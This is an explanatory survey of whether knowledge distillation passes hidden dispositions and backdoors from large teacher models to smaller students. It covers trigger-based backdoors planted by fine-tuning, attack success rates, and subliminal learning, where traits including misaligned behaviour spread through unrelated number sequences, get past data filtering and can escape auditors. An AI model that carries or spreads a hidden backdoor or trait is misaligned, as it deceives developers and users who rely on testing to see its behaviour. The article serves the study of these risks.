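# Whether distilling large AI models into smaller ones passes on hidden dispositions and backdoors

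## Distillation, teachers, students and hidden dispositions

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large language model and the student a smaller one that costs less to run. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and picks one. Distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's tokens or to match the teacher's probabilities. This training does not separate the behaviour the developer wants from everything else the teacher does, so the student may also pick up biases, misaligned tendencies or behaviours that someone planted. Whether it does depends on the form of distillation, the training data and how the two models are related.

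### Why developers distil

Small models can run on a phone or on a company's own machines, so private data stays there. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* adds that small models are cheaper to run and easier to update.

Distillation also reduces the data and computing time needed to train small models. The French company Mistral used a parent model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, of a network; "24B" for short) to make the 3B, 8B and 14B models in *Ministral 3* (2026). Their training took 1 to 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen3 family and 15 trillion for Llama 3. According to figures from Qwen's developers cited by Thinking Machines Lab, distillation for reasoning brought a student to 74.4% on a competition mathematics test in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning, which gives feedback only on whole attempts,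 reached 67.6% in 17,920.

Distillation is common. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models, from 0.6B to 30B, that learned from teachers of 32B and 235B. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google pretrained its Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which has an effective 2.3B parameters, in a similar way to Gemma 3. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemma 3 among the model families that use distillation. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) relayed a report that Apple could train small models on Gemini's answers and written-out reasoning. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* later said that Apple's whole new family, which includes a 3B model for its devices, was distilled from unspecified Gemini models. Apple itself says only that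 the models were "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Chinese developers also distil American companies' models, which could weaken US limits on chip sales, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

*Ministral 3* reports that students scored better when the teacher used in their pretraining had already gone through post-training, the stage that shapes how a model follows instructions and talks to users. They did better still when that stage had included optimisation for human preferences. Developers therefore have a practical reason to use teachers whose dispositions are already well established.

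### Dispositions, biases and backdoors

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs, such as by flattering the user. It is hidden if the developers did not intend it and ordinary use or testing may not show it. A bias is a disposition to favor or disfavor something, such as a social group, a company or a political view.

A backdoor is a narrower kind of behaviour, one that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a phrase or a topic, and the behaviour may be anything from a change of style to compliance with harmful requests. Attackers typically plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. This matters for distillation because, as Mansurov and colleagues explain, a broad property shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions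 in many texts, while a backdoor does not change them where the trigger is absent.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 300 harmful requests, with another language model judging the answers. If a model gave harmful answers to 180 of the 300 requests with the trigger and to 15 without it, its attack success rate would be 60% and its false trigger rate 5%. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two rates the conditional gap, which in this example would be 55 percentage points.

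The gap matters because a false trigger rate can be above zero without a backdoor. Students that De Muri and colleagues distilled from a clean teacher gave harmful answers to about 10% of the requests, and to about 20% after distillation on mathematics problems. A backdoor's failure to transfer is informative only if the backdoor worked in the teacher, so careful experiments check that first. Fu and colleagues' teachers all had attack success rates of at least 85% and false trigger rates of at most 10%.

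### Three forms of distillation

T(v | c) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v after the context c, which is the prompt plus any part of the answer before v. S(v | c) is the corresponding probability for the student. Training makes many small changes to the student's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the student is from its target.

In sequence distillation the teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers as it would on text by a person. The loss is the cross-entropy on each token yₜ that the teacher wrote:

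L = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ), where the teacher wrote y

The loss is small when the student assigns high probability to the tokens the teacher produced. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this form of distillation works even when the teacher is accessible just through a company's interface or has a different vocabulary from the student.

Logit distillation starts from a fixed dataset, which may hold the teacher's answers or any other text. Both models process it, and at every position the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The usual loss is the forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

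L = Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) log [T(v | cₜ) / S(v | cₜ)], on fixed text

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that the KL divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's equals cross-entropy against the teacher's whole distribution, minus a term that the student cannot affect, so minimising one minimises the other. Logit distillation is named after logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Some developers first flatten the distributions with a temperature above 1, which gives unlikely tokens more weight.

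Logit distillation needs the teacher's probabilities and, in its plain form, a vocabulary shared by teacher and student. Even models in the same family can have different output sizes. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) paired a 4B Gemma 3 teacher with a 1B student. The teacher had 262,208 output slots and the student had 262,144 vocabulary entries, so the study rescaled the teacher's probabilities over the shared tokens.

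On-policy distillation reverses the roles in the writing. The student answers the prompts, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position of the student's answer, and training moves the student towards them. Then the updated student writes new answers and the cycle repeats. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ S(v | cₜ) log [S(v | cₜ) / T(v | cₜ)], where the student wrote y

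The extra trouble arises because errors compound. A student trained only on the teacher's text has no guidance once an early mistake leads it to a situation the teacher's answers never covered. Song and Zheng cite a classical result from imitation learning that a small error ε per step can, in the worst case, add up to a total error of order εn² over n steps.

Developers often combine these forms. Qwen3's small models trained first on teacher text and then on-policy. This order makes sense because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it has little effect on tokens the student almost never produces. Thinking Machines Lab explains that training on teacher text makes the student more likely to produce them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other model families whose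 developers report on-policy methods.

Sequence and on-policy distillation differ in the target, the direction of the divergence and which model generates the text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Fu and colleagues, who found that backdoors passed more strongly with on-policy distillation, therefore added a control that applied reverse KL to fixed teacher answers.

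### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens A, B and C. In some context, an ordinary teacher gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while a backdoored teacher gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The planted behaviour begins with C, which the backdoor has made five times as likely. The student starts as an exact copy of the ordinary teacher.

Under sequence distillation, the student gets one token. That token is A nine times in ten, whichever teacher produced it, and the update is then identical. The backdoored teacher produces C 5% of the time, so twenty draws from it have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no C. Thinking Machines Lab points out that sampling is unbiased, meaning that over enough draws the average update is the one the full probabilities would have given. But a long context seldom occurs twice in a training set, so in practice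 the student gets a single draw from each.

Under logit distillation, the student gets all three numbers every time. The table shows whether this raises or lowers each token's score, and the relative size of each change. With the ordinary teacher, none of the scores would change.

| Token | Student at the start | Backdoored teacher | Push under forward KL | Push under full reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
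| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.033 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.040 | +0.016 |

Forward KL pushes C up harder because it weights the discrepancy by the teacher's 0.05. Reverse KL weights it by the student's 0.01.

The last column assumes that the developer computes the whole sum over the vocabulary, but many developers don't. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation scores only the token the student wrote, using log(S/T). That score is 0 for A, 0.59 for B and −1.61 for C. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the scores average 0.037, which equals the full reverse KL, so the shortcut is correct on average. But the score for a single draw is zero nine times in ten, and this student writes C only once in a hundred draws.

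A compromise is to use only the student's K most probable tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses K = 16. With K = 2 in the example, and both distributions rescaled over A and B, training would still push the student away from B, but not towards C. So on-policy methods can differ in how much of the teacher's distribution reaches the student.

### What imitation leaves open

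All three losses are sums over the contexts in the training data, so a student could match its teacher on every training example and still differ from it elsewhere. If no training input contains a backdoor's trigger, no term in the loss rewards the triggered behaviour. De Muri and colleagues found that the trigger words of several published backdoors were rare or absent in the instructions of Alpaca, a popular training dataset, and gave this as the reason those backdoors mostly failed to reach students. On-policy distillation gives the student guidance on a wider range of answers, but the developer still supplies the prompts.

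A student model processes every context with the same weights, so an update on one input also shifts its outputs on others, in ways that depend on its initial weights. Subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait, relies on this effect.

The fine-tuning method also limits what can change in the student. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A square matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA addition of rank 32 has 262,144, or 1.6% as many. LoRA is popular for experiments because it saves memory, but it can learn less than full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics runs, LoRA at rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after training on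 teacher text and by 6% after on-policy distillation. A trait that fails to pass to the student under LoRA might therefore still pass under full fine-tuning.

### Which teacher and which student

In the simplest experiment on hidden dispositions, researchers fine-tune a copy of a model to have the trait and use the original as the student. The teacher and student are then the same size and share starting weights. Fu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mansurov and colleagues did it with Qwen3-1.7B and a 4B Gemma model. Because the student is no smaller than the teacher, such an experiment cannot show what compression does to a trait. But related teachers of the same size are also used in practice. Zhang's survey includes earlier checkpoints and specialised versions of a model among the teachers in use. Thinking Machines Lab planned to teach Qwen3-8B-Base with a 32B model, but used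 Qwen3-8B instead because it worked slightly better.

Most developers do something closer to distilling a teacher into a smaller student from the same family. Fu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Mansurov and colleagues distilled Qwen3-1.7B into Qwen3-0.6B. Models in one family usually have nearly the same vocabulary, which makes logit distillation easy, but they do not normally share weights. When Mansurov and colleagues used logit distillation on ordinary text, the smaller student acquired less of the teacher's backdoor than the same-size one. Because the two students differed both in size and in whether they shared weights with the teacher, we can't tell from this comparison which factor made the difference.

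Smaller students from another model family share even less with their teacher. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen and Llama models. Vocabularies generally differ between families, so developers tend to train the student on the teacher's text, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends on-policy distillation to models with different vocabularies.

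A smaller student normally cannot share its teacher's starting weights because the teacher's weight matrices have the wrong shape for the smaller network. For example, Ministral 3 14B has 40 layers and passes 5,120 numbers from each layer to the next, while the 3B model has 26 layers and passes 3,072. Developers who build a small model from scratch give it random weights and pretrain it separately.

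Pruning is the exception. Mistral cut its 24B parent model down to 14B, then 8B, then 3B. At each step it removed the layers that amplified their input least, reduced the network's width and dropped the less active units inside each layer, then trained the smaller network by logit distillation from the 24B parent. Much of the parent's function survives pruning. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), a 15B model pruned to 8B reached a validation loss of about 2.05 after a short retraining, while a randomly initialised network of the same size reached 3.95. A pruned student could therefore carry part of a parent's bias or backdoor before distillation begins.

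This complicates some of the best-known experiments. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that the company pruned its 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B and then distilled them using logits from the 8B and 70B models. De Muri and colleagues' main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the student, a pairing they chose so that the vocabularies would match. That student descends from the same 8B network as its teacher. Fu and colleagues' 3B and 1B Llama models also descend from that network. Both pairs test smaller students from the same family, but neither shows what would happen between networks with no weights in common. The post-trained Qwen3-8B has a looser tie to its larger relatives, because Qwen's developers distilled it from the 32B or the 235B model before releasing it.

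## Traits passed through data that never mentions them

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data, in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. They told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model also preferred owls after training on those numbers. Filtering, which deletes training examples that show or mention an unwanted trait, gives little protection here because the sequences contain no reference to owls.

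### The number-sequence experiment

The experiment begins by giving the teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction that it reads before each conversation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* with a prompt that starts "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher continues short lists of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest. The student starts as the original model, without the cat prompt. It learns to write the teacher's answers, a method called sequence distillation, and then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

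The teacher is the student's starting model with an extra instruction, so the two are the same size and have the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed to the student. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models, so most later work on the mechanism uses small open models.

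Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning, and both prompted and fine-tuned teachers transmitted them. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as harmless traits. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues altered the internal activations of two 7B teachers and distilled them on benign data only. They tested the students on 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The transfer ratio, meaning how much of the teacher's shift reached the student, was as high as 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama 2, the ratios were 0.25 and 0.32 once the alteration had passed a threshold.

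Training on numbers might by itself change a model's favourite animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a trait's probability varies during training on unbiased data, and that the variation depends strongly on the trait's initial probability. Experiments therefore need a control student that learns from a neutral teacher.

Two findings suggest that the numbers don't pass on the preference through a code. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had another language model remove any sequence with a conceivable link to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code. The students still acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, although any capable model could learn from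 a real code.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single training step. The teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher then takes one small gradient step, which changes its weights by D and lowers a trait loss, such as the cross-entropy on answers that praise owls. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on some unrelated inputs with respect to its weights. Multiplying J by a small change in the weights gives the approximate change in those outputs, so the teacher's outputs on the unrelated inputs now differ from the student's by about JD.

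The student trains to close that gap. With a squared-error loss,

L = ½ |f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)|²

the gradient at θ₀ is about −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. One imitation step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJD, and the product of this move with D is

D · (ηJᵀJD) = η |JD|²

The product of the student's move with D is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. Since D points downhill on the trait loss, a small move whose product with D is positive lowers that loss. If the product is zero, the loss stays the same to first order. The student therefore moves towards the trait, or at least not away from it, although no training example concerns the trait. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy puts a matrix that depends on the model's probabilities between Jᵀ and J, but the product still cannot be negative.

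Suppose a network has two weights and one unrelated output, with J = (1, 1) and D = (1, 0). The teacher has raised its first weight by 1, which raises the unrelated output by JD = 1. Imitation pushes the student along JᵀJD = (1, 1), whose dot product with D is 1. With a step size of ½, the student's weights change by (½, ½), and it now matches the teacher exactly on the unrelated data. It has acquired half of the teacher's change in the first weight, plus a change in the second weight that the teacher never made.

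If J = (0, 1), the unrelated output does not depend on the first weight. Then JD = 0, so the teacher's outputs are the same as before and the student's weights do not change. In a real network with many outputs, JD is rarely exactly zero, but the theorem sets no minimum on how much of the trait passes to the student.

The guarantee fails when the student starts from different weights, because it then has its own Jacobian K. Even ignoring the differences in output that existed before the teacher acquired the trait, the student moves along KᵀJD, whose product with D is (KD)·(JD) and can have either sign. With K = (−1, 1) and the same J = (1, 1) and D = (1, 0), the student moves along (−1, 1) and the product is −1. Even a positive product would mean little, since moving along D may not lower the trait loss from a different starting point.

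The argument also fails for large steps, because J describes only small changes. Suppose a network has one weight w, starting at 0, and its unrelated output is w − w². If the teacher moves to w = 0.1, its output becomes 0.09, and imitation raises the student's weight. If the teacher moves to w = 2, its output becomes −2, and imitation lowers the student's weight, away from the teacher's. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as applying only near the shared weights. A teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but in practice the student may recover a smaller fraction of the move.

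Real training takes thousands of steps, so *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first one. It uses Cloud and colleagues' toy version of the effect, in which a small network classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student, which had the same size and starting weights, trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its accuracy on real digits still averaged 55%, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

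In this toy setting, the trait is the ability to recognise digits. The imitation gradient aligned with the trait gradient on 78% of the steps, but the alignment was weak. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 means two directions are unrelated and 1 means they are the same. When Kitkana and Arora removed this alignment from each update, the student's accuracy dropped to 10%, though it matched the extra outputs as well as before. The weak but persistent alignment was therefore enough to teach the student most of what it learned about digits.

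*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same kind of network mathematically and reaches a compatible result. Over many steps the squared form no longer holds, because the weights drift and the teacher learns from many examples, but a component that can only help the student remains. The number of extra outputs limits how many independent features can pass through them.

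### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

The theorem does not identify which numbers transmit a preference for owls. In 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed that entangled tokens cause the transfer. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final internal vector and that token's output vector. In Qwen2.5-7B these vectors have 3,584 components, far fewer than there are tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learns to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

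Entanglement is hard to measure consistently. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) explains that the term can mean that two tokens' probabilities rise together or that their output vectors point in similar directions. Models also differ in whether they store a number as one token or split it into several. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the association disappeared when the comparison covered only numbers of the same length.

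The order of the numbers can affect transfer, which should not happen if entangled tokens are the whole explanation and the frequency of each number carries the trait. Transfer fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's answers, and Schrodi and colleagues got the same result with Qwen and Gemma. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result in small models without chat training. They replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies for the first number in each answer. These artificial sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer between 160M-parameter teachers and students from the same Pythia model, but only 5–36% in 1B OLMo models. How much of the signal lies in frequencies alone evidently depends on the model.

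Schrodi and colleagues also removed the entangled tokens from the training signal, and the preference still passed. They attributed the transfer instead to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher have both written "412, 5", and the cat-lover would write 3 next while the owl-lover would write 7. The next digit is evidence about which teacher is writing. At most other positions both would write the same thing, so the student learns nothing about the trait. According to *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), about 5% of the tokens carry most of the signal. Training that ignored these tokens mostly prevented the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

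The informative positions may be few, but on average they favour the teacher that wrote the data over a neutral one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves a simple version of this. The proof uses the difference between an answer's log-probability under the biased teacher and its log-probability under a neutral one. Averaged over the biased teacher's own answers, this difference equals the KL divergence between the two teachers, which is positive whenever they differ.

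Research on divergence tokens has not settled what causes the transfer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing a token's entangled neighbours made the transfer collapse. It concludes that entanglement is one cause in some set-ups, but that divergence tokens may carry most of the signal for preferences. It does not establish how much each contributes.

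A more radical view is that the numbers' relation to the trait is essentially arbitrary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) models the teacher as a random network that turns a bias into a scrambled shift in the distribution of numbers it produces. Only a student with the same weights can recover the bias from that shift. When the study added random noise to the weights of teacher and student models, transfer became 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama, which supports this view.

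### A single steering vector

To explain how a student turns the signal in its data into a general preference, Blank and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns one steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 4B Gemma 3 model, always with the same model as teacher and student, and trained the students with rank-8 LoRA.

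To find the teacher's vector, the researchers recorded the model's activations on many number prompts, with the cat instruction and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference. To find the student's vector, they compared its activations before and after training, using the neutral instruction both times. The student's vector aligned more and more with the teacher's during training. In control students, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed near 0.1.

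Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Students that train on the numbers acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher's vector to a model without the prompt and let it write numbers | Students acquire the trait |
| Reset the trained student's activations along its own vector to their original values | More than half of the trait disappears |
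| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The trait appears without any training |

The results also held for code and for a teacher that had acquired its trait through fine-tuning. A Llama-3.1-8B teacher passed on a preference for tigers by rewording ordinary text. In Qwen, the student's vector reproduced only part of the cat preference, and resetting the vector left some of the preference in place, so a single vector explains most but not all of the effect.

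Nief and colleagues provide independent support for the vector account. A LoRA addition can be broken down into directions ordered by size, and below rank 64 the largest direction alone recovered most of the effect. The vector account also fits the other explanations. Divergence tokens are places in the data where a vector in the teacher changes the next token. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* finds that, at least in its experiments, entanglement is what one internal direction looks like after the output layer turns it into token scores.

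When Blank and colleagues added a random vector to a teacher, students learned that vector too, but it had no meaning and produced no recognisable trait. A vector passes from teacher to student whether or not it has a meaning, but a trait passes only if the vector can produce that trait in the model by itself.

This predicts which traits should transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the untrained model with the teacher's vector and counted how often it named the animal. They then trained students and counted again. In Qwen, the two counts correlated at 0.75. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student acquired a preference for them. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students acquired that preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

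The prediction is useful, but it may be less specific to steering than it looks. Tang and colleagues found the same correlation in Pythia-160M, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, which is easier to measure. The teacher's preference doesn't fully predict transfer either. When they trained teachers on documents that expressed a love of bears, moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about as biased, but their students acquired substantially less of the bias. According to *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, there is still no reliable way to predict which traits a training process will pass on.

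Students may also acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 different favourite colours and found that students often moved towards similar colours. Nief and colleagues saw students of wolf-loving teachers choose the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers choose bees. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* argues that such experiments cannot show whether a student learns to like the animal or only to mention it, because the teacher always likes it. Blank and colleagues observed that a student that loves cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference.

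Findings on prompted teachers conflict directly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* examined students' activations and found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers did not. Blank and colleagues did find this imitation in their main experiments, which used prompted teachers. Until someone explains the difference, the steering-vector account is best supported where a researcher has deliberately put a steering vector into the teacher.

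#### The role of the optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, also affects whether the student learns the vector. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also scales each weight's update according to the typical size of that weight's gradients. Blank and colleagues found that Adam transmitted the cat preference and plain SGD did not, even when SGD reached a similarly low training loss. A few LoRA weights had very large gradients that outweighed the small, consistent push along the teacher's vector. When the researchers froze Adam's scales and used them in SGD, SGD transmitted the preference too.

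Later results show that Adam helps traits transfer but is not essential. Nief and colleagues obtained transfer with plain SGD after tuning its settings, although Blank and colleagues could not replicate this. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with SGD in Pythia-160M, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

### Why so much data

Demonstrations with numbers usually need tens of thousands of examples, and new examples work much better than repeated ones. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (Feng, 2026), training twice on 25,800 examples transmitted a cat preference better than training up to 40 times on 10,000. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that students often moved from a vaguely related trait to the intended one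 as the dataset grew.

Subliminal learning may need so much data because a small dataset contains too little information about the trait, or because single sampled tokens convey that information too noisily. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by comparing training on sampled tokens (sequence distillation) with training on the teacher's full probabilities (logit distillation), using the same number sequences. They added a known vector to a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 2 9B, and trained a vector in an otherwise frozen copy of the model. With full probabilities, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly, so the small dataset did contain the information. With sampled tokens, recovery remained well short of that even after tens of thousands of sequences.

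The gradient derivation explains why noise does so much damage. If v is the teacher's vector and s the student's, the student's push at each step is approximately

F(v − s) − noise

where F is JᵀJ with the probability weighting mentioned above. F stretches each component of the vector according to how much that component affects the writing of numbers. Suppose that v has two equal components, (1, 1), and that F multiplies them by 1 and 0.01. The first step then points along (1, 0.01) and almost misses the second component. Training has to continue for hundreds of steps before that component catches up.

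The noise accumulates over the same steps. In a component with multiplier λ, its variance eventually reaches about 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of tokens in the dataset. With 1,000 tokens, the typical error is about 0.03 in the first component and 0.32 in the second. Reducing the second to 0.03 requires 100,000 tokens. More steps on the same data cannot reduce these errors because the sampled tokens stay the same.

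Chen and colleagues found this pattern in practice. With 500 sequences of sampled tokens, the student's vector was closest to the teacher's after 100 steps and then moved away from it. Each doubling of the data delayed this turning point, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 steps. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts, which again suggests that noise causes the problem. However, these students learned only a single vector, so the analysis may not fully apply to LoRA or full fine-tuning.

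The number experiments may overstate how much data subliminal learning needs in practice, because developers who use logit or on-policy distillation give the student the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with a Pythia-160M teacher and student that shared starting weights. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

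### LoRA rank, full fine-tuning and the system prompt

Nief and colleagues found that the effect can be fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers from teachers of the same model at many LoRA ranks, where a higher rank allows a more complex change to the weights. Transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and declined at higher ones. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and neither did Blank and colleagues in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 7B or 8B parameters.

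Feng showed that it was premature to call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, as Nief and colleagues had. The question matters because a LoRA artifact would hardly concern companies that distil models by changing every weight. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, low ranks transmitted the cat preference from 10,000 examples and the inverted U disappeared. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with that many examples at any learning rate, but succeeded with more data. At 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank transmitted owl and dog preferences, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in their much smaller Pythia model.

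The simplest explanation is that low-rank training makes the trait easier to learn from few examples because it leaves the student fewer other ways to fit the numbers. But when Feng trained a 1B OLMo 2 student on selected pairs of better and worse answers instead of numbers, the student acquired more of the trait in open-ended answers at higher ranks. The reason is not yet known.

The finding that trait transfer depends on the system prompt has held up better. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using one system prompt, then asked for their favourite animal under another. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and the ChatGPT prompt differs only in the names of the model and its maker. At LoRA rank 32, the students named the wolf in the following percentages of answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model:

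| Prompt during training | Test with Qwen prompt | Test with empty prompt | Test with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt lost nearly all of its wolf preference when the prompt was empty. The remaining 12.9% is almost the same as the 13.0% for the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt, so it probably comes more from the empty prompt than from anything the student inherited. The ChatGPT prompt seems to have a similar effect, at around 19%.

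Nief and colleagues traced the dependence to particular words. Most of the effect returned when they switched on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and little was left when they switched it on everywhere except at that word. Training had attached the preference to a piece of text present in every example. When the system prompt was empty, the preference attached instead to the markers that divide a chat into turns, and without those markers it did not transfer.

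This makes the trait fragile in a laboratory but less so in a product, because a chatbot usually runs with the same chat markers in training and in use, and often with the same system prompt. An auditor is the person most likely to change the prompt, and could then miss a preference that ordinary users would encounter. Sampling answers can also hide a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" was rising steadily. The answers were sampled only from the most likely tokens, a common practice, and this had kept "cat" out of them.

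### From a large teacher to a smaller student

Most of the evidence so far comes from students that are the same size as their teachers and have the same starting weights. The theorem is of little use when a developer distils a 32B teacher into an 8B student with its own pretraining, because the step D is a list of changes to the teacher's weights and the smaller network has no matching set of weights. The steering vector account also predicts that transfer between different models will be difficult, since they represent the same concept along different directions. Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own vector for a trait and found that this made it worse at predicting the numbers a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written. Transfer is still possible without the theorem's guarantee, and Tang and colleagues found some between small models without shared weights, though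 it was usually weaker.

A teacher and student often share starting weights when they are related models of the same size, as when a model learns from a specialised version of itself. In these cases the student often sees the teacher's full probabilities as well. Traits can also pass between checkpoints from different points in training. Tang and colleagues tested every pairing of 13 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-160M, training the students on number sequences. Transfer was weak when both checkpoints were early and strong when both were late. Some checkpoints were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one, so a test that uses a single checkpoint as both teacher and student could underestimate the risk.

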